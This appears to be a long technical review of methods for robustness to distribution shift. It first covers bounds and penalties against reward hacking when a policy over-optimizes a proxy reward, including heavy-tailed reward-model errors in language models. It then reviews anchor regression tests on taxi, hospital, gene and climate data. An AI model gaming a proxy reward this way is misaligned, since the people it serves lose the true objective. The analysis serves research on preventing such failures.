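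Let G_proxy and G_true be the new policy's average gains over the base policy, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

G_true ≥ (1/r) (G_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how much more often the new policy reaches some situations than the base policy does. It is the ratio of the new frequency to the old one, averaged over the situations that the new policy reaches, minus 1. If the new policy always produces a situation that the base policy produces once in 1,000 times, χ² is 999.

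The bound holds because, when both rewards are standardized, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder with variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing how often situations arise can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²) χ²). Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore maximize the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy.

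Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case over all true rewards that have a correlation of r with the proxy. This gives

G_true ≥ r G_proxy − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − G_proxy²).

This bound is never lower than the earlier one, but both guarantee an improvement exactly when G_proxy is larger than √((1 − r²) χ²).

To see how the bounds work in the dosing example, suppose the base policy spreads doses evenly between 0 and 2, except that one patient in 1,000 gets a dose of 3. The correlation between dose and benefit is then about 0.994.

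| New policy | Actual gain in benefit | Guaranteed gain (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Guaranteed gain (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses spread evenly from 1.8 to 2 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Dose of 3 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dose of 5 for everyone | −2 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

A few patients at a dose of 3 are enough for both bounds to handle that dose correctly. But neither bound applies to a policy that enters situations the base policy never reached. Liu and colleagues note that the true reward in those situations can be arbitrarily bad. Without the few patients at a dose of 3, the correlation would be 1 and λ would be zero, just as the anchor penalty is. The analyst would then have to forbid doses above 2.

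Liu and colleagues also give a version for true rewards that are weighted sums of known features. This version lets an analyst use outside knowledge, but it would help in the dosing example only if one of the features changed its behaviour at a dose of 2.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty on five tasks, including simulated traffic control and insulin dosing. In all five, maximizing the proxy without a penalty gave a lower true reward than the base policy, while adding the χ² penalty at its best strength gave a higher one. However, they found the best strength by comparing true rewards, which an analyst normally can't observe.

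The penalty also has to compare the situations that policies reach, not just their actions. For instance, slightly lower insulin doses can add up to very different glucose levels. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a minimum gain in true reward.

### Errors with heavy tails

Developers of language models commonly base the penalty on a different measure, the *KL divergence*, which averages the logarithm of the frequency ratio. For the policy that gives everyone a dose of 3, the KL divergence is only about 6.9, while χ² is 999.

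Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty can be too weak. They write the proxy as the true value plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL divergence from the base policy close to zero, but their true value is hardly higher than the base policy's.

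These policies make extreme errors slightly more common. Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³. Raising the average error by 10 takes a KL divergence of about 0.1 if errors above 1,000 become more common, but only about 0.0002 if errors above one million do. The χ² divergence avoids this problem as long as the error has a finite variance. In this example, raising the average error by 10 requires a χ² divergence of at least 133, whichever errors become more common.

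Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which score the text that language models write, and found that the scores mostly appeared to have light tails. They also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit.

The error must be independent of the true value even when one only selects the cases with the highest proxy values. In one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples, the true value V has a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact unless V lies between −1 and 1, when its error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every V and have light tails. But almost all very high proxy values come from cases with V between −1 and 1, so stricter selection can't raise the average of V above 1. They think some dependence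 between error and true value explains why long optimization against small reward models reduces true quality in experiments.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish two forms of Goodhart's law in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. In the weak form, optimizing the proxy too much is useless, and in the strong form it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error determines which form occurs. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization remains useful if the target has a heavier tail than the error.

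This work assumed that the error was independent of the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. In one of their examples, the target averages 1, and large errors occur mostly where the target is close to zero. Among cases with a proxy value above m, the average target falls roughly as 1/m^(k−1), where a larger k means a lighter tail. With k = 3, the average is about 0.01 at m = 10. Lighter tails make the target fall faster in this example, whereas heavy tails cause the harm when errors are independent.

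Majka and El-Mhamdi also treat the case in which target and error are jointly normal. Let V_T and V_E be their variances and C their covariance. If V_T is larger than V_E, the average target among cases with a proxy value above m grows like

m (V_T + C) / (V_T + V_E + 2C).

The fraction is the slope from regressing the target on the proxy, and in a normal distribution that slope is the same in the middle as in the tails. The training data are enough to determine it, so extremal Goodhart cannot occur. Assuming normality is the optimization counterpart of assuming linearity in anchor regression.

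### Stopping before the target falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a stopping rule instead of a penalty. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, and treats a reward as a direction in the space of these frequencies. At first, training can move straight in the direction of the proxy reward, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°. But frequencies can't fall below zero, so the policy eventually reaches a boundary and has to continue along it. If the new direction is more than 90° from the true reward, the true reward starts to fall.

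The rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. If a training step is at an angle φ to the proxy reward, it may be at an angle of up to φ + θ to the true reward. The true reward is certain not to fall only if this sum is at most 90°. Training should therefore stop as soon as

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy reward vector).

With θ = 30°, training stops when the rate of progress drops below half its maximum. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if this rate only decreases, no other stopping point along the path has a higher worst-case true reward.

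They tested this in small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented this every time, but following it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

A limit on the angle is hard to estimate from training data because it covers every state, including those that never occurred in training. If the only possible doses are 0, 1 and 2, dose and benefit point in the same direction and θ is zero. Adding a dose of 3 increases the angle to about 51°, and also adding 4 and 5 increases it to about 117°. An analyst who estimated θ from the training doses would set it to zero and never stop early.

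### How much optimization is safe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that knows its environment and finds the best possible policy for a proxy that depends only on outcomes. The paper gives conditions under which this leads to catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. A catastrophe means performing below a threshold that is no higher than the performance of the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes.

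Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, because reaching extreme outcomes takes skill. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results, much as a maximum dose of 2 does in the dosing example. The argument assumes a fixed proxy, so it doesn't cover a designer who can correct the proxy as problems appear.

*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* argues more optimistically that extremal failures and selection on noise are mistakes of over-optimization that people should be able to avoid. This seems right for a drug with a known maximum dose. If individual benefits have a standard deviation of 1, the average patient at a dose of 3 does two standard deviations worse than the proxy predicts, so testing a handful of patients at that dose would reveal the threshold. Covering the whole range is much harder for a language model, since Kwa and colleagues put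 the number of possible texts in their search at more than 10^2000.

Thresholds may also be uncommon. In Shen and Meinshausen's comparison on real data, straight lines often extrapolated fairly well, and in most of Karwowski and colleagues' cases, the true reward never fell. But Shen and Meinshausen did not test what happens when an optimizer seeks out the points where the proxy is highest. Karwowski and colleagues generated their rewards at random, so their result may not carry over to proxies that people design or train.

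A preference for simple functions helps only if the target is simple too. In the dosing example, a method with this preference would learn that benefit equals dose, which fits every training patient perfectly but is wrong for doses above 2.

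## Tests on data from cities, hospitals and cells

According to the theorem, anchor regression should outperform least squares when conditions change in the same directions as they did across the training environments, but by a larger amount. The true equations are unknown for real data, so one has to judge from a study's design whether its test shift lay in those directions. The tests below range from cases where it almost certainly did to cases where it certainly did not.

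### Bicycle rentals and taxi fares

Rothenhäusler and colleagues predicted 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, with the day as the anchor. The 90% quantile of the daily errors, the level exceeded on only one day in ten, was about 10% lower for anchor regression with γ near 2 than for least squares.

This is a favourable test for the method. The data contain more than 700 days, so a new day from the same period is unlikely to differ in a direction that none of the others did. The best γ was also small, covering shifts only about 1.4 times as large as the typical one in training.

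Londschien tested CVaR anchor regression on a much bigger change. The task was to predict the logarithm of what a passenger pays for a New York yellow taxi trip from its distance and duration, the time, the number of passengers, the rate code and the payment type. The training data were 6.03 million trips from July 2019, with the 261 pickup zones as the anchor. The test data were 202,790 trips from April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

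Londschien compared ordinary anchor regression (α = 1) with versions that penalize only the worst half, fifth or tenth of the data, using a linear model, boosted trees and a small neural network. In all three, lowering α and γ together reduced the error in the worst tenth of zones, weighted by their number of trips, while the average error stayed about the same. Among fits with similar average errors, the improvement extended to roughly the worst fifth of zones.

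However, Londschien matched the fits by their average error in April 2020, which an analyst in July 2019 could not have known. So the test shows that better settings existed, but not that anyone could have found them in advance.

It is also unclear whether the pandemic's shift lay in directions seen in training. The anchor recorded where a trip began, but the pandemic affected every zone at once. Zones already differed in congestion, so a city-wide fall in traffic may have resembled the difference between a busy zone and a quiet one. If passengers also began to tip differently, that would have changed the outcome directly, perhaps in a way unlike any difference between zones.

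### Air pollution in an unseen season

*Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* tests its methods on hourly levels of fine-particle pollution in five Chinese cities, mostly from 2013 to 2015. The predictors are mainly weather readings, such as humidity, dew point, pressure and wind. For each city, Oberst and colleagues tested on each season in turn after training on the other three, which gives 20 tests. They used temperature as a noisy measurement of the anchor, so it was available in training but not for prediction.

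They chose the penalty λ, which is γ − 1, from the range 0 to 40 by holding out one training season at a time. This gave λ = 0, which is least squares, in 11 of the 20 tests and λ = 40 in the other nine. These choices are probably not very reliable, since they are always at one end of the range and are based on three held-out seasons from a single year. In the nine tests with λ = 40, a larger value might have scored better.

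The main results cover only these nine tests, in which least squares had an average squared error of 0.537:

| Method | Average error | Tests won against least squares | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor regression | 0.531 | 6 of 9 | 0.041 | 0.006 |
| Targeted anchor regression | 0.525 | 8 of 9 | 0.061 | 0.001 |
| Least squares, actual temperature as a predictor | 0.536 | 5 of 9 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
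| Least squares, season's average temperature in place of the actual one | 0.569 | 4 of 9 | 0.072 | 0.150 |

Anchor regression therefore reduced the error by about 1% on average, and targeted anchor regression by about 2%. In the other 11 tests, anchor regression was identical to least squares, so its average reduction in error falls from 0.006 to about 0.003 when all 20 tests are included.

Targeted anchor regression used the mean and variance of the temperature in the held-out season, which a forecaster would know fairly well from past years. The variance mattered. When the temperature was assumed constant within the season, which gives the method in the last row of the table, targeted anchor regression did worse than ordinary least squares.

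Anchor regression achieved its gains by putting more weight on humidity and dew point than least squares did, while targeted anchor regression achieved its gains by putting less weight on them and adjusting the intercept.

The study also tried the correction for noisy measurements, using two copies of the temperature with artificial noise added. Anchor regression had an average error of 0.531 with either one or two noisy copies. This is as expected, because the copies had a reliability of 0.9, and at λ = 40 that much noise only reduces the squared shift covered from 41 to 37. The artificial errors were independent by design, so the test does not show whether the errors in two real measurements would be independent enough.

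Temperature varied in training, so a colder winter or hotter summer is a larger shift in a direction already seen. But seasons also differ in other ways. If households burn coal for heating only in winter, for example, a model trained on the other three seasons has no data on the resulting pollution, and a linear effect of temperature would not predict it.

### Hospitals the model has never seen

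The largest test of anchor regression so far uses about 10 million observations of 400,000 intensive care patients. Londschien and colleagues predicted two blood values, lactate four hours ahead and creatinine 24 hours ahead, both on a logarithmic scale. They also predicted whether a patient would have circulatory failure within eight hours or acute kidney injury within 48 hours. The anchor was the database each patient came from.

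They divided the nine databases into two groups before testing:

- Six core databases come from the United States, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria. The test on each of them used a model trained on the other five.
- Three databases that they expected to be very different served only for testing, with models trained on all six core databases. One covers 12 hospitals around Chicago and has sparser records, one comes from a Chinese children's hospital, and one contains only patients with suspected infections at another Chinese hospital.

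For creatinine, anchor boosting reduced the squared error by around 1% on four of the nine databases and by around 3% at the children's hospital. Linear anchor regression reduced it by 1% to 3% on three databases, including the children's hospital, and by less on two others. For kidney injury, the study used the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model picks out rare events. Anchor boosting raised this area by about 1% on some databases and by about 4% at the children's hospital. Some combinations of task and hospital did not improve.

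These gains are small, but earlier large comparisons of other methods for the same kind of problem often found no advantage over simple baselines.

The gains would be harder to achieve in practice, because they depend on a good choice of γ. When γ was chosen by holding out one core database at a time, it was usually between 1 and 4. Londschien and colleagues consider this reasonable for the core databases but too small for the three unusual ones, where the potential gains were largest.

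The children's hospital, for example, has an average log creatinine of −0.38, while the core averages lie between 0.12 and 0.27. It is about ten times as far from the mean of the core averages as a typical core database is. If the shift in the prediction error were equally large, covering it would take a γ of about 100. This calculation is rough, since the predictors may account for much of the difference, but nothing in the core databases would lead an analyst to choose such a large value.

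Outside knowledge about the size of the shift may not solve this either. For the linear models, the best γ also depended on the ordinary penalty that keeps weights small. When Londschien and colleagues made that penalty ten times as strong, the best γ became about ten times smaller. They know of no theory that explains this. Because of this dependence, γ no longer simply measures how large a shift the model can handle.

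### Why the penalty helps in hospitals

The theorem covers only a small part of the changes that a new hospital could bring, because the averages of five or six training databases differ in at most four or five directions. Some unusual features of the test hospitals did occur in training. For instance, one of the core databases includes newborns, so the models were trained on some very young patients before the test at the children's hospital. But the shift at any new hospital is unlikely to have been entirely within those four or five directions.

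Londschien and colleagues also tried the type of admission, insurance, ward and year as anchors, combined with the database, and separately the patient's identity. They also tried the diagnosis codes that hospitals usually assign at the end of a stay. These codes depend on how the illness developed, which violates the assumption that nothing else in the model causes the anchor. When predicting lactate, linear anchor regression with each of these anchors could still improve on least squares at the same three databases. Boosting gave similar but noisier results.

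They conclude that the method tolerates some violations of its assumptions, which is useful for anyone without a perfect anchor. But the same result weakens the case that the gains come from the mechanism in the theorem. If quite different anchors all help, including one that the theorem rules out, the penalty may work partly for some other reason, such as discouraging weights that fit peculiarities of the training data.

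The theorem also assumes that the noise stays the same in a new hospital. In these data, some hospitals' patients are harder to predict than others', so the differences in error between hospitals were much larger than any gain from the anchor penalty. The hospital with the largest error therefore did not necessarily have the largest shift, and comparing worst-case errors across hospitals is a weak test of robustness.

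### What a borrowed model is worth in local patients

To put hospitals on a common scale, Londschien and colleagues measured how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model of its own. They drew samples of 25, 35, 50 and more patients from each test hospital, trained models on these patients alone, and repeated this 20 times.

The gains rank differently on this scale. At the children's hospital, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the borrowed creatinine models, so even a 3% improvement was worth few patients. Elsewhere, gains that looked minor were worth much more. The best γ roughly doubled the number of local patients needed to match the borrowed model in one database for boosting and in three for the linear method. A model trained on local patients improves slowly once it has a fair amount of data, so lowering its error by 1% can take many more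 patients.

The study also tested a compromise, in which a hospital adjusts the borrowed model to its own data. For linear models, the hospital fits new weights with a penalty for moving away from the borrowed ones. For boosted trees, it keeps each tree's rules for dividing patients into groups and updates only each group's prediction. This takes less data than learning the rules from scratch.

A hospital with very few local patients should use the borrowed model unchanged. With more, it should adjust the model, and with a great many, it should ignore the outside data. For five of the six core databases, the borrowed boosted-tree model performed about as well as one trained on 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, depending on the hospital and the task. The outside data stopped helping once there were about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. These figures were lower for the Austrian database. For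 blood values at the children's hospital, the borrowed model performed only as well as one trained on about 100 local patients.

Anchor regression is thus most useful for a hospital that has almost no data of its own. Londschien and colleagues say its predictions in new hospitals are rather poor in absolute terms, and that data from even a few local patients would be very valuable.

In a much smaller hospital study, Shen and colleagues used 31 variables to predict a patient's average heart rate on the third day in intensive care. They trained on 784 observations from four regions of the United States and tested on 67 from a Boston hospital. Anchor regression and group DRO were no better than least squares on the pooled data, while DRIG was clearly better.

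With only four regions, anchor regression could use few directions of shift, whereas DRIG could also use differences in variance. But no region qualified as the reference environment that DRIG's main theorem requires. The test was also too small to detect gains like those in the larger study. If the errors are roughly normal, each method's mean squared error over 67 observations has a standard error of about 17%. Comparing methods on the same patients reduces this uncertainty, but probably not enough to detect a difference of 1%.

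### Gene expression, where researchers choose the shift

Experiments on cells let researchers control the direction of the shift. A large public dataset from 2022 records gene activity in single human cells, some undisturbed and others with one gene suppressed. Two of the studies use this dataset, with opposite conclusions about anchor regression.

Kostin and colleagues chose 28 genes and predicted the activity of each from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data consisted of undisturbed cells and cells in which one of the three predictor genes had been suppressed. The test data combined new cells in which the same gene was suppressed with cells in which a different predictor gene was suppressed. Three possible training sets and four test mixtures for each of the 28 genes gave 336 comparisons.

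When the test data contained only the gene suppression seen in training, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors. Both did worse than least squares once the test data included cells with a different gene suppressed. In the mixture with 33% of such cells, the losses on those cells outweighed the gains on the rest, which still had the shift seen in training.

The worst-case robust predictor, which relies less on variables that never shifted in training, did better than all of these methods. Its advantage grew with the share of cells that had an unseen shift. Its error stayed fairly stable as the test cells moved further from the normal state, while the errors of anchor regression and DRIG rose considerably.

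Shen and colleagues used nine of the ten most active genes to predict the tenth. They trained on 11,485 undisturbed cells and ten groups of 100 to 500 cells, each with a different one of the ten genes suppressed. They tested on cells in which a gene outside the ten was suppressed. Both DRIG and anchor regression had lower worst-case errors than least squares, and DRIG was better than anchor regression in most test environments. Group DRO did worse than either. Raising γ above about 5 made little further difference.

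The model only has data on ten genes, so suppressing a gene it has never encountered can affect its predictions only by shifting those ten. All ten had been suppressed in training. If the effects are linear and each suppression really changed its gene, the training shifts span all possible combinations, so the new suppression does not shift the ten genes in an unseen direction. By contrast, only one of the three predictors in the test of Kostin and colleagues had been suppressed in training. This is probably the main reason the rankings differ, although the two studies also used different genes and numbers of predictors.

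Shen and colleagues' choice of test environments may also have enlarged the advantage over least squares. From hundreds of suppressed genes, they kept the 50 for which least squares trained on undisturbed cells had the largest errors. This focuses the test on large shifts, as they intended, but it also selects cases where that baseline happened to do badly. The selection doesn't obviously favour DRIG over anchor regression.

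As in the hospital tests, a little data from the new setting helped a great deal. With a fairly small number of labelled cells from the test environments, the adaptive versions DRIG-A and DRIG-A+ did better than every method that used only the training data. DRIG-A+ also did better than least squares fitted to the new cells, though its advantage shrank as the number of new cells grew.

### Few settings, hindsight and small gains

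Large datasets can make this evidence look stronger than it is. Evidence of robustness depends on how many different changes a study tests, and that number is small here even with millions of observations. The taxi data cover only one pandemic. The pollution data contain 20 combinations of city and season, but a cold winter may affect several cities at once. The two gene studies share one dataset, and both hospital studies include records from the same Boston hospital.

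With so few settings, chance can explain some of the results. In the pollution data, anchor regression beat least squares in six of nine tests, and targeted anchor regression won eight. If the tests were independent, a method with no real advantage would win at least six about 25% of the time and at least eight about 2% of the time. But the tests were not fully independent.

Several of the comparisons also rely on hindsight. The hospital gains depend on having a good γ for each hospital, and the taxi comparison matches settings by their results on the test data. The researchers in these studies were all testing their own methods. They also report unfavourable results, such as the failure of anchor regression in the small heart-rate study, but nobody has yet run an independent comparison of these methods across all the datasets.

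The gains were also far smaller than in the example of two hospitals with different dosing policies. The real shifts may have been mild or mostly in directions that the penalty does not cover, or least squares may have relied little on the predictors that shifted. The error figures alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, and only the gene experiments varied the direction of the shift by design.

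None of the tests includes a proxy that matched its target perfectly in training. Every predictor made errors in training, so the anchor penalty always had residuals to penalize. Field data are poorly suited to testing a perfect match, because someone would have to know in advance where the proxy and the target diverge, and then collect outcomes beyond that point.

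## Climate science: detecting forced change under unfamiliar variability

Climate researchers can run tests that hospitals can't, because they know the true forced change in a simulated climate and can control how that climate changes. They then have to apply their methods to the real climate, whose natural variability may be larger than in the simulations.

Observed temperatures combine a *forced response* with *internal variability*. The forced response is the effect of influences from outside the climate system, such as greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions, the sun and aerosols (small airborne particles that mostly cool the climate). Internal variability arises within the climate system, for example when the Pacific Ocean releases more heat in some decades than in others.

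Researchers can separate the forced response from internal variability in a climate model by running the model many times with the same outside influences but different starting conditions. Internal variability differs from run to run and mostly averages out, so the average over the runs is close to the forced response. There is only one run of the real climate, so researchers use simulations to learn a *fingerprint*, a map of weights that turns one year's temperature map into an estimate of the forced response.

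Estimates of how much recent warming could be internal variability depend on the climate model used. *Robust detection of forced warming* (Sippel, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the size of unforced 40-year trends varies up to tenfold between models. The world warmed by about 0.76°C from 1980 to 2019. That is at least five times the standard deviation of unforced trends in a group of low-variability models, but only about twice the standard deviation in some high-variability ones.

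### How an anchor changes a fingerprint

Suppose outside influences warm two regions equally, by F, while internal variability A affects the first region twice as strongly as the second:

- X₁ = F + 2A + ε₁
- X₂ = F + A + ε₂

A and the noise terms have variance 1, and the weights must sum to 1 to preserve the size of uniform warming. With A as the anchor, anchor regression gives the first region a weight of (1 − γ)/(2 + γ) and the second a weight of (1 + 2γ)/(2 + γ). Least squares (γ = 1) gives the first region zero weight, while γ = 5 gives weights of −0.57 and 1.57. The negative weight subtracts variability that the two regions share.

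The table shows the resulting errors in the estimate of average forced warming, leaving out the noise:

| Real climate | Plain average | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variability as in the models, but larger (A = 2) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Variability that warms only the second region, by 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Forced warming of 1 in the first region and 2 in the second | 0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

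The anchor regression theorem covers only the first row. The variability in the second row has a pattern that never occurred in the models. In the third row, the models are wrong about the forced response, which the theorem assumes is the same in training and use. The anchor penalty makes the estimate worse in the second and third rows.

### Warming since 1980

Sippel and colleagues trained on annual temperature maps with 2,592 grid cells from CMIP5 and CMIP6, two international collections of climate simulations. The maps covered the historical period and scenarios up to 2100. The outcome was each model's forced global warming, which they estimated by averaging at least three runs and smoothing the result. The anchor was decadal internal variability, the difference between global temperature in one run and the average over that model's runs, smoothed over ten years. Nobody can measure this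 variability reliably in the real climate, but the method needs it only in training.

They tried 19 values of γ from 1 to 100,000, each with 100 strengths of an ordinary penalty that keeps the weights small. For each combination, they used climate models left out of the fitting to calculate the prediction error and the correlation between the errors and the anchor. Beyond some point, reducing one increases the other, so they kept two compromises. The first gave both goals equal weight, and the second, with a γ of 500, put 90% of the weight on reducing the correlation. Taken literally, a γ of 500 covers variability about 22 times as large as in training, but the ordinary penalty also affects what γ means, as it did in the hospital data.

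The first experiment trained on climate models with low variability and tested on models whose decadal variability was about twice as large. Prediction errors rose by 72% to 79% for conventional methods and by 35% to 43% for anchor regression. The standard deviation of unforced 40-year trends rose by 82% for global mean temperature, but by only 43% and 28% for the two anchor regression estimates.

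This is stronger evidence than the taxi or hospital gains, because Sippel and colleagues chose γ without using the test models. But they sorted the climate models by the size of the anchor, so the test shift was mostly the kind the method is meant to handle.

The fingerprint with equal weighting gives a forced trend of 0.8°C over the 40 years when applied to observations, with a range of 0.77 to 0.85°C across datasets. This is slightly more than the observed warming, so internal variability may have had a small cooling effect. Ordinary ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) gives 0.79°C, so the anchor hardly changed the best estimate and mainly changed how much of the trend internal variability could plausibly explain.

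To estimate that amount, Sippel and colleagues used 1.65 standard deviations of the unforced trends. Unforced trends exceed that value in one direction only 5% of the time. In the low-variability models, the standard deviation for anchor regression was 0.072°C, so internal variability could explain about 0.12°C, or 15% of the forced trend. Outside causes must then account for the remaining 85%, which is a lower limit rather than a best estimate. The study reports the same figure for the climate model with median variability.

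| Internal variability taken from | Minimum share with outside causes, global mean temperature | Minimum share, anchor regression |
|---|---|---|
| Median climate model | 76% | 85% |
| Climate model with the highest variability | 10% | 56% |

The second experiment artificially enlarged the variability. Doubling the ten main patterns of decadal variability lowered the minimum share for the median model from 85% to about 75%, and doubling all internal variability lowered it to about 70%. With the ten patterns doubled, the observed trend still exceeded two standard deviations in every climate model for anchor regression, but not in the most variable models for global mean temperature. In the median model, internal variability would have to be more than six times as large before anchor regression failed to detect forced warming, compared with four times for global mean temperature.

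The doubling experiment enlarged patterns that the climate models already contained, so it does not test for variability that they lack. It also goes beyond what the theorem guarantees. This anchor covers only one direction, the average temperature pattern that accompanies global decadal variability in the training models, and the ten patterns need not lie along it.

The anchor also doesn't fully meet the theorem's assumptions. Sippel and colleagues calculated it from the same temperatures they used as predictors, so it reflects the ocean and atmosphere processes behind the variability but is not an outside cause of them. They also acknowledge that outside influences might change how internal variability behaves, in which case the two could not be fully separated even in simulations. The improvement in the high-variability models is therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem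 is.

### Telling one outside influence from another

Detecting that warming has outside causes does not identify those causes. *A direct approach to detection and attribution of climate change* (2019) proposed predicting one influence from the temperature map while using another as the anchor. *Robust detection and attribution of climate change under interventions* (Székely, Sippel and colleagues, 2022) developed this further. Its first test was to predict the *forcing* from carbon dioxide (its effect on the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre) in a single climate model where the sun's strength could change.

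In training, the solar constant (the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere) varied by up to 6 watts per square metre in either direction. In the test it varied by 25. The errors below are root mean squared errors, in watts per square metre:

| Method | Error, normal sun | Error, strong solar changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression (γ = 1) | 0.33 | 1.32 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 100) | 0.42 | 0.62 |

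A shift about four times as large as in training needs a γ of at least 17, so γ = 100 was more than enough. The extra protection raised the error by about a quarter when there were no solar changes, but cut it by more than half when there were.

This case is nearly ideal for anchor regression. Székely and colleagues made the training data by scaling down the average temperature pattern from the strong solar simulations, so the test shift was almost exactly a larger version of the training shift.

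The second, harder test used 27 groups of related CMIP6 models, with 102 runs of 165 simulated years each. In each of 50 random splits, half of the groups were used for training and half for testing. One task was to predict greenhouse gas forcing with aerosols as the anchor, and the other was to predict aerosol forcing with carbon dioxide as the anchor.

For greenhouse gases, anchor regression roughly halved the part of the error that aerosols explained, from about 0.2 to 0.1, with almost no change in the total error. A test then checked whether the predicted forcing followed the true forcing more closely than expected by chance. It wrongly found a greenhouse gas effect in 5.0% of runs without one, as intended, and correctly found one in 99.3% of historical runs. These rates are averages over the groups of models, and in two groups the rate of false findings was about 40%. A low average therefore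 does not ensure a low rate in a climate unlike most of the simulated ones.

The procedure chose a γ of one million, the largest value available, in 47 of the 50 splits. It usually chose the same value in the aerosol task, although any γ of 100 or more gave similar results. A γ of one million would protect against aerosol forcing a thousand times as strong, which nobody expects, so the chosen value is a poor guide to the size of likely shifts.

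The linear penalty also had limits in the aerosol task. Above a carbon dioxide forcing of about 0.75 watts per square metre, the errors followed an almost straight trend that the linear anchor had not removed. Adding the square of the forcing as a second anchor reduced a general measure of dependence between errors and anchor from 0.27 to 0.14. It also raised the prediction error from 0.30 to 0.33 and the average rate of false findings from 3.8% to 6.2%. The added anchor could correct only a curve that appeared in the training data.

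Greenhouse gases and aerosols also rose together over the historical period, so the robustness set includes larger versions of that joint change but not a future in which aerosols fall while carbon dioxide keeps rising. The historical simulations end in 2014, so this test reveals little about such a future. Simulations in which only one influence changes would add the missing direction of shift, and Székely and colleagues suggest including them in training.

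### Forced warming in each region

*Out-of-distribution robustness for multivariate analysis via causal regularisation* (Durand, Varando and colleagues, 2025) extends anchor regression to multiple outcomes. Its version of the theorem holds for any loss that is linear in the variances and covariances of X and Y. It therefore covers multiple regression, partial least squares and reduced-rank regression, which predicts many outcomes from a few combinations of predictors. It does not cover canonical correlation analysis, because correlations are divided by standard deviations and so are not linear in the variances.

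They used reduced-rank regression to estimate the forced response at every point on a temperature map, again with global decadal variability as the anchor. Four climate models with low variability served for training and three with higher variability for testing. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain:

| Method | R², training models | R², test models |
|---|---|---|
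| No anchor penalty | 0.510 | 0.506 |
| γ = 5 | 0.500 | 0.537 |
| γ = 100 | 0.487 | 0.533 |

The gain was modest and uneven, and most of it came with the smaller γ. Predictions improved most in the northern hemisphere and got worse in places where the errors had moved in the opposite direction to global variability. Durand and colleagues suggest using regional measures of variability as anchors, because a global one doesn't always represent what happens locally. Regional anchors would also add directions to the robustness set.

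### Optimal fingerprinting and neural networks

The standard method, *optimal fingerprinting*, works in the other direction. It treats the observations as a sum of simulated response patterns, such as one for human influences and one for natural influences, and estimates a scaling factor for each. A factor of 1 means the simulated response has the right size. Researchers count an influence as detected if the confidence interval for its factor excludes zero. The method gives less weight to places where the models have large internal variability.

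In the two-region example, this gives the same weights as least squares. Anchor regression gives the weights that optimal fingerprinting would choose if the variance of A were γ times as large. Some earlier studies guarded against underestimated variability by inflating all of it, which widens the confidence intervals but leaves the weights unchanged. Anchor regression instead changes the weights to avoid one particular kind of variability.

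Estimating the variability is difficult even when climate models simulate it correctly. In one simulated setting in *Regularized Fingerprinting with Linearly Optimal Weight Matrix in Detection and Attribution* (2025), intervals that should have contained the true human factor 95% of the time did so 82%, 93% and 95% of the time for three versions of the method. Real coverage could be worse, because these simulations did not include cases where every climate model has the wrong variability.

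Neural networks can learn curved relations and use several variables at once, but they have no comparable guarantee. *Disentangling Internal and Forced Climate Variability with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) trains networks on simulations from five climate models, covering 1880 to 2100. As in the study by Sippel and colleagues, the training data therefore include more warming than has happened so far, so today's warming is probably within the training range, although today's variability may not be.

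The broadest comparison, *Forced Component Estimation Statistical Method Intercomparison Project (ForceSMIP)* (Wills, Deser and colleagues, 2026), covered 30 methods, including neural networks, fingerprinting and an anchor method from Durand's group. Participants trained on the same five climate models and then estimated the forced response from 1950 to 2022 in ten unlabelled datasets. Five came from climate models outside the training set, and one contained real observations. Participants did not know which was which, so they could not tune their methods to the observations.

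Many kinds of method did well on the simulated climates, and their ranking depended on the variable and the measure of accuracy. But methods with similar accuracy on simulations could give very different patterns of forced change when applied to observations. Accuracy on unseen climate models was therefore not enough to determine which estimate of the real forced response to believe.

### Errors that every climate model shares

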